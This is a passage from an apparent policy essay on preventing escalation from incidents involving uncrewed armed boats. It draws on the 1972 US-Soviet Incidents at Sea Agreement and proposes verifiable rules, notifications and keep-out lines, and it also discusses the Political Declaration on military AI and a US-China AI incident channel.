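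The elements also do not address the decision to fire first in a tense peace, because that decision falls mainly under the UN Charter's rules on the use of force and the group's scope is narrower. Turkey put on record its understanding that the text permits functions a person has authorised in advance, including self-protection. Self-protection is the most likely reason for a boat to fire before a war.

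Limits on area, duration and number of engagements would still help by keeping a mistake small, whatever the negotiators' reasons for including them. The December draft would also require states to investigate incidents that may break humanitarian law, but the investigations would be internal, and states would have no duty to explain anything to the government whose ship was hit. The new mandate covers "other possible measures" alongside humanitarian law, so a state could propose such a duty there.

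### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The best-known model for such a duty is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968.

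The agreement set rules for ships and aircraft that met outside territorial waters. Ships had to keep well clear of each other and signal their intentions with agreed codes. Ship crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Aircraft crews could not simulate attacks on ships either. Each government normally gave three to five days' notice of activities that would endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended protection from simulated attacks to civilian ships.

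Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. This let each side protest about a reckless captain without starting a public quarrel between governments. The agreement set no limit on the number of ships and no minimum distance between them, because the negotiators could not agree on a figure. Compliance was easy to check without inspectors, because officers could see for themselves whether a gun was pointing at their ship's bridge.

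American naval officials later reported far fewer dangerous encounters and credited the agreement. Relations between the two countries also improved in the early 1970s, so the agreement may not explain the whole decline. But it continued to operate in the early 1980s, when relations were much worse, which suggests that both navies found it useful.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union seems to have worked best against encounters that neither government wanted, and poorly when one of them wanted to make a point. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed, to assert its position in a dispute over the right of passage there. The two governments settled the legal question the following year. In April 2016 Russian jets repeatedly flew very close to the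 American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, in what US officials described as simulated attacks.

The United States and China have similar but looser arrangements. Their forces have held talks on maritime safety under a 1998 agreement. In 2014 both navies accepted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, under which captains should avoid aiming fire-control radars at other ships. The two defence ministries added their own rules of behaviour later that year. All of these arrangements were written with crews in mind.

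### A version for uncrewed craft

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he describes it as a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. He thinks it could build on existing talks between the United States and China. In a 2021 report for the think tank CNAS, he and Paul Scharre also suggested marking autonomous systems and declaring some areas off limits to them.

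These proposals leave the details to negotiators. For the disputed strait, the two navies might adopt rules like these:

| Situation | What a crewed ship does | What an uncrewed craft does | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close approach | Signals its course and keeps clear | Stays at least 1 kilometre from the rival's crewed ships | Yes, by radar |
| Weapons and radar | Aims neither at the other side's craft | Keeps its gun in the stowed position and its fire-control radar off | Yes, with cameras and radar receivers |
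| Lost link | Warns the owner if it sees a craft behaving oddly | Sends an agreed "no contact" signal, holds fire and leaves | Partly, because a craft could send the signal falsely |
| Craft found adrift | Calls the owner before touching it | Neither resists nor destroys itself | Only when it happens |
| Shot or collision | Reports it within an hour and helps survivors | Stops using force and sends its records ashore | Partly, because the owner holds the records |

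In the earlier example of two boats whose instructions turned a close approach into gunfire, the second rule in the table would have kept the first boat's fire-control radar off. Neither navy would have to reveal its code or guess the other's, because each would promise behaviour that the other can observe.

The last rule needs an addition for software, because boats that run the same version share its faults. The owner could agree to recall every boat running that version until engineers find the cause, and the rival could watch them leave. The recall would be a much more convincing apology than a statement. But it would be expensive, and a rival could try to provoke an accident to clear the strait, so the owner might promise a recall only for incidents that kill someone.

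**Marking.** A light, a painted symbol or a radio code could show that a craft has no one aboard. A captain who sees the mark has less reason to fear an ambush and knows that sinking the craft would kill no one. In Lin-Greenberg's games, however, players could be more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft, so a mark might also invite attacks. A second mark could show whether a weapon is in automatic mode, but the owner could fake it with a switch. Navies would presumably drop both marks in a war, because the marks would help an enemy choose targets.

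Rival navies could agree to tell each other when and where their armed uncrewed boats will operate, for example in a stated area from Monday to Thursday. Each would then be less likely to mistake the boats' arrival for the start of an attack. Naming a broad area would reveal much less than naming routes. Notices also help after an accident, because a boat found outside its announced area or days is more likely to have gone astray than one that appeared without warning.

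Rival navies could agree on keep-out rules for their armed boats. If each side holds its boats three nautical miles back from an agreed line, the boats are at least six miles apart. If spoofing puts each of them a mile out of position, four miles remain. Two boats heading straight for each other, each at 30 knots, would take four minutes to cover that distance, long enough for an officer to call the other side by radio. Anyone with a radar can check the rule, whatever software the boats run. The political difficulty is that a government that accepts a line in disputed waters may seem to give up its claim. Negotiators could state that the line has no bearing on sovereignty, or measure the distance from each side's ships instead.

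### The Political Declaration on military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the widest existing measure on military AI outside Geneva. The United States launched it in February 2023, and Horowitz counts sixty countries that have endorsed it. Their commitments, which are not legally binding, include having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, training personnel to recognise the limits of their systems, testing those systems throughout their service, and being able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways.

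The promises resemble rules that the United States already had, so they required little change from Washington. They may have more effect on countries with no policy of their own. But the declaration has two weaknesses as a tool for controlling escalation: China and Russia did not endorse it, and it covers how each country manages its own systems, with no procedure for encounters between rivals' systems. The first version also called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that clause before other countries endorsed the text. Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar promise about nuclear weapons a year later, in November 2024.

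### The American and Chinese channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement, as reported in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

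The channel's usefulness to a theatre commander depends on what counts as an incident. The term could cover an AI agent that breaks into a foreign company's computers as well as a drone boat that fires by mistake. An official who understands software companies could handle the first case, but the second needs a duty officer who can reach a fleet within minutes. The first message sent through the channel should be simple. If a boat has fired without orders, its owner can immediately give the boat's position, confirm that other boats have received an order to hold fire, and promise to explain the cause later.

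A standard message can also back up a government's claim that an attack was an accident by reporting something the rival can check, such as a group of boats turning away. The rival's staff can confirm this on radar within minutes, long before engineers on either side know what went wrong.

### Why rivals may refuse or cheat

The countries most likely to confront each other in a crisis have a poor record of answering each other's calls. In August 2022, China suspended several military talks with the United States, including those on maritime safety, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The maritime talks resumed only in April 2024. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China declined the US defense secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart. American officials consider such channels most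 valuable when relations are bad, while Chinese officials have often treated them as a benefit that depends on good relations.

There are exceptions, such as the 2016 talks that led China to return an American underwater drone within a week, but those governments had days to talk, while the patrol boat's captain may have minutes. A theatre commander should therefore plan for nobody answering. An agreement can make both sides less dependent on calls by setting in advance what each does after an accident, for instance that both pull back three miles and wait an hour.

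A rival may also cheat. It could follow every rule for years, then use the trust it has earned to bring armed boats close before a surprise attack. Verification would give little warning, because the decisive change could be a software update. The best protection for a state is to sign only rules that would leave it safe if the other side broke them without notice. A navy that would lose its main ships if the rival's boats crossed a one-kilometre line should ask for ten kilometres or keep its defences ready. By the earlier arithmetic, the rival would then have little reason to attempt a violation, because it would gain little.

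Ambiguity can also be useful to governments, and that obstacle is harder to remove through negotiation. Nobody outside Russia could prove whether jamming or an order had sent its drones into Poland in September 2025. A government that uses such incursions to test its neighbours' defences benefits from the doubt and will not want its drones to broadcast their owner and route. Some leaders may also want an opponent to fear their machines, as players did in RAND's wargame. A promise that the boats will always hold back would weaken that threat.

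Agreements can also favour whichever state relies least on the machines they restrict. If one navy has hundreds of uncrewed boats and the other has a large coastguard and a fishing militia, a rule that keeps only uncrewed craft out of the strait mainly restrains the first. The 1972 agreement avoided this problem because both navies had similar ships and similar worries about them. A fair rule for the strait would probably have to cover the militia as well, and the state that uses the militia would resist that.

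The Soviet Union and the United States also reached their agreement after several years of collisions had convinced both navies that the danger was real. Since Acton and colleagues found little concern about inadvertent escalation in China or Russia, American officials may first have to persuade their counterparts that the problem exists. Officers could start with joint tabletop exercises in which each side describes how its crews would react to an uncrewed boat that strays, jams signals or fires. Neither side would have to disclose software, and both might find that they interpret the same move differently.
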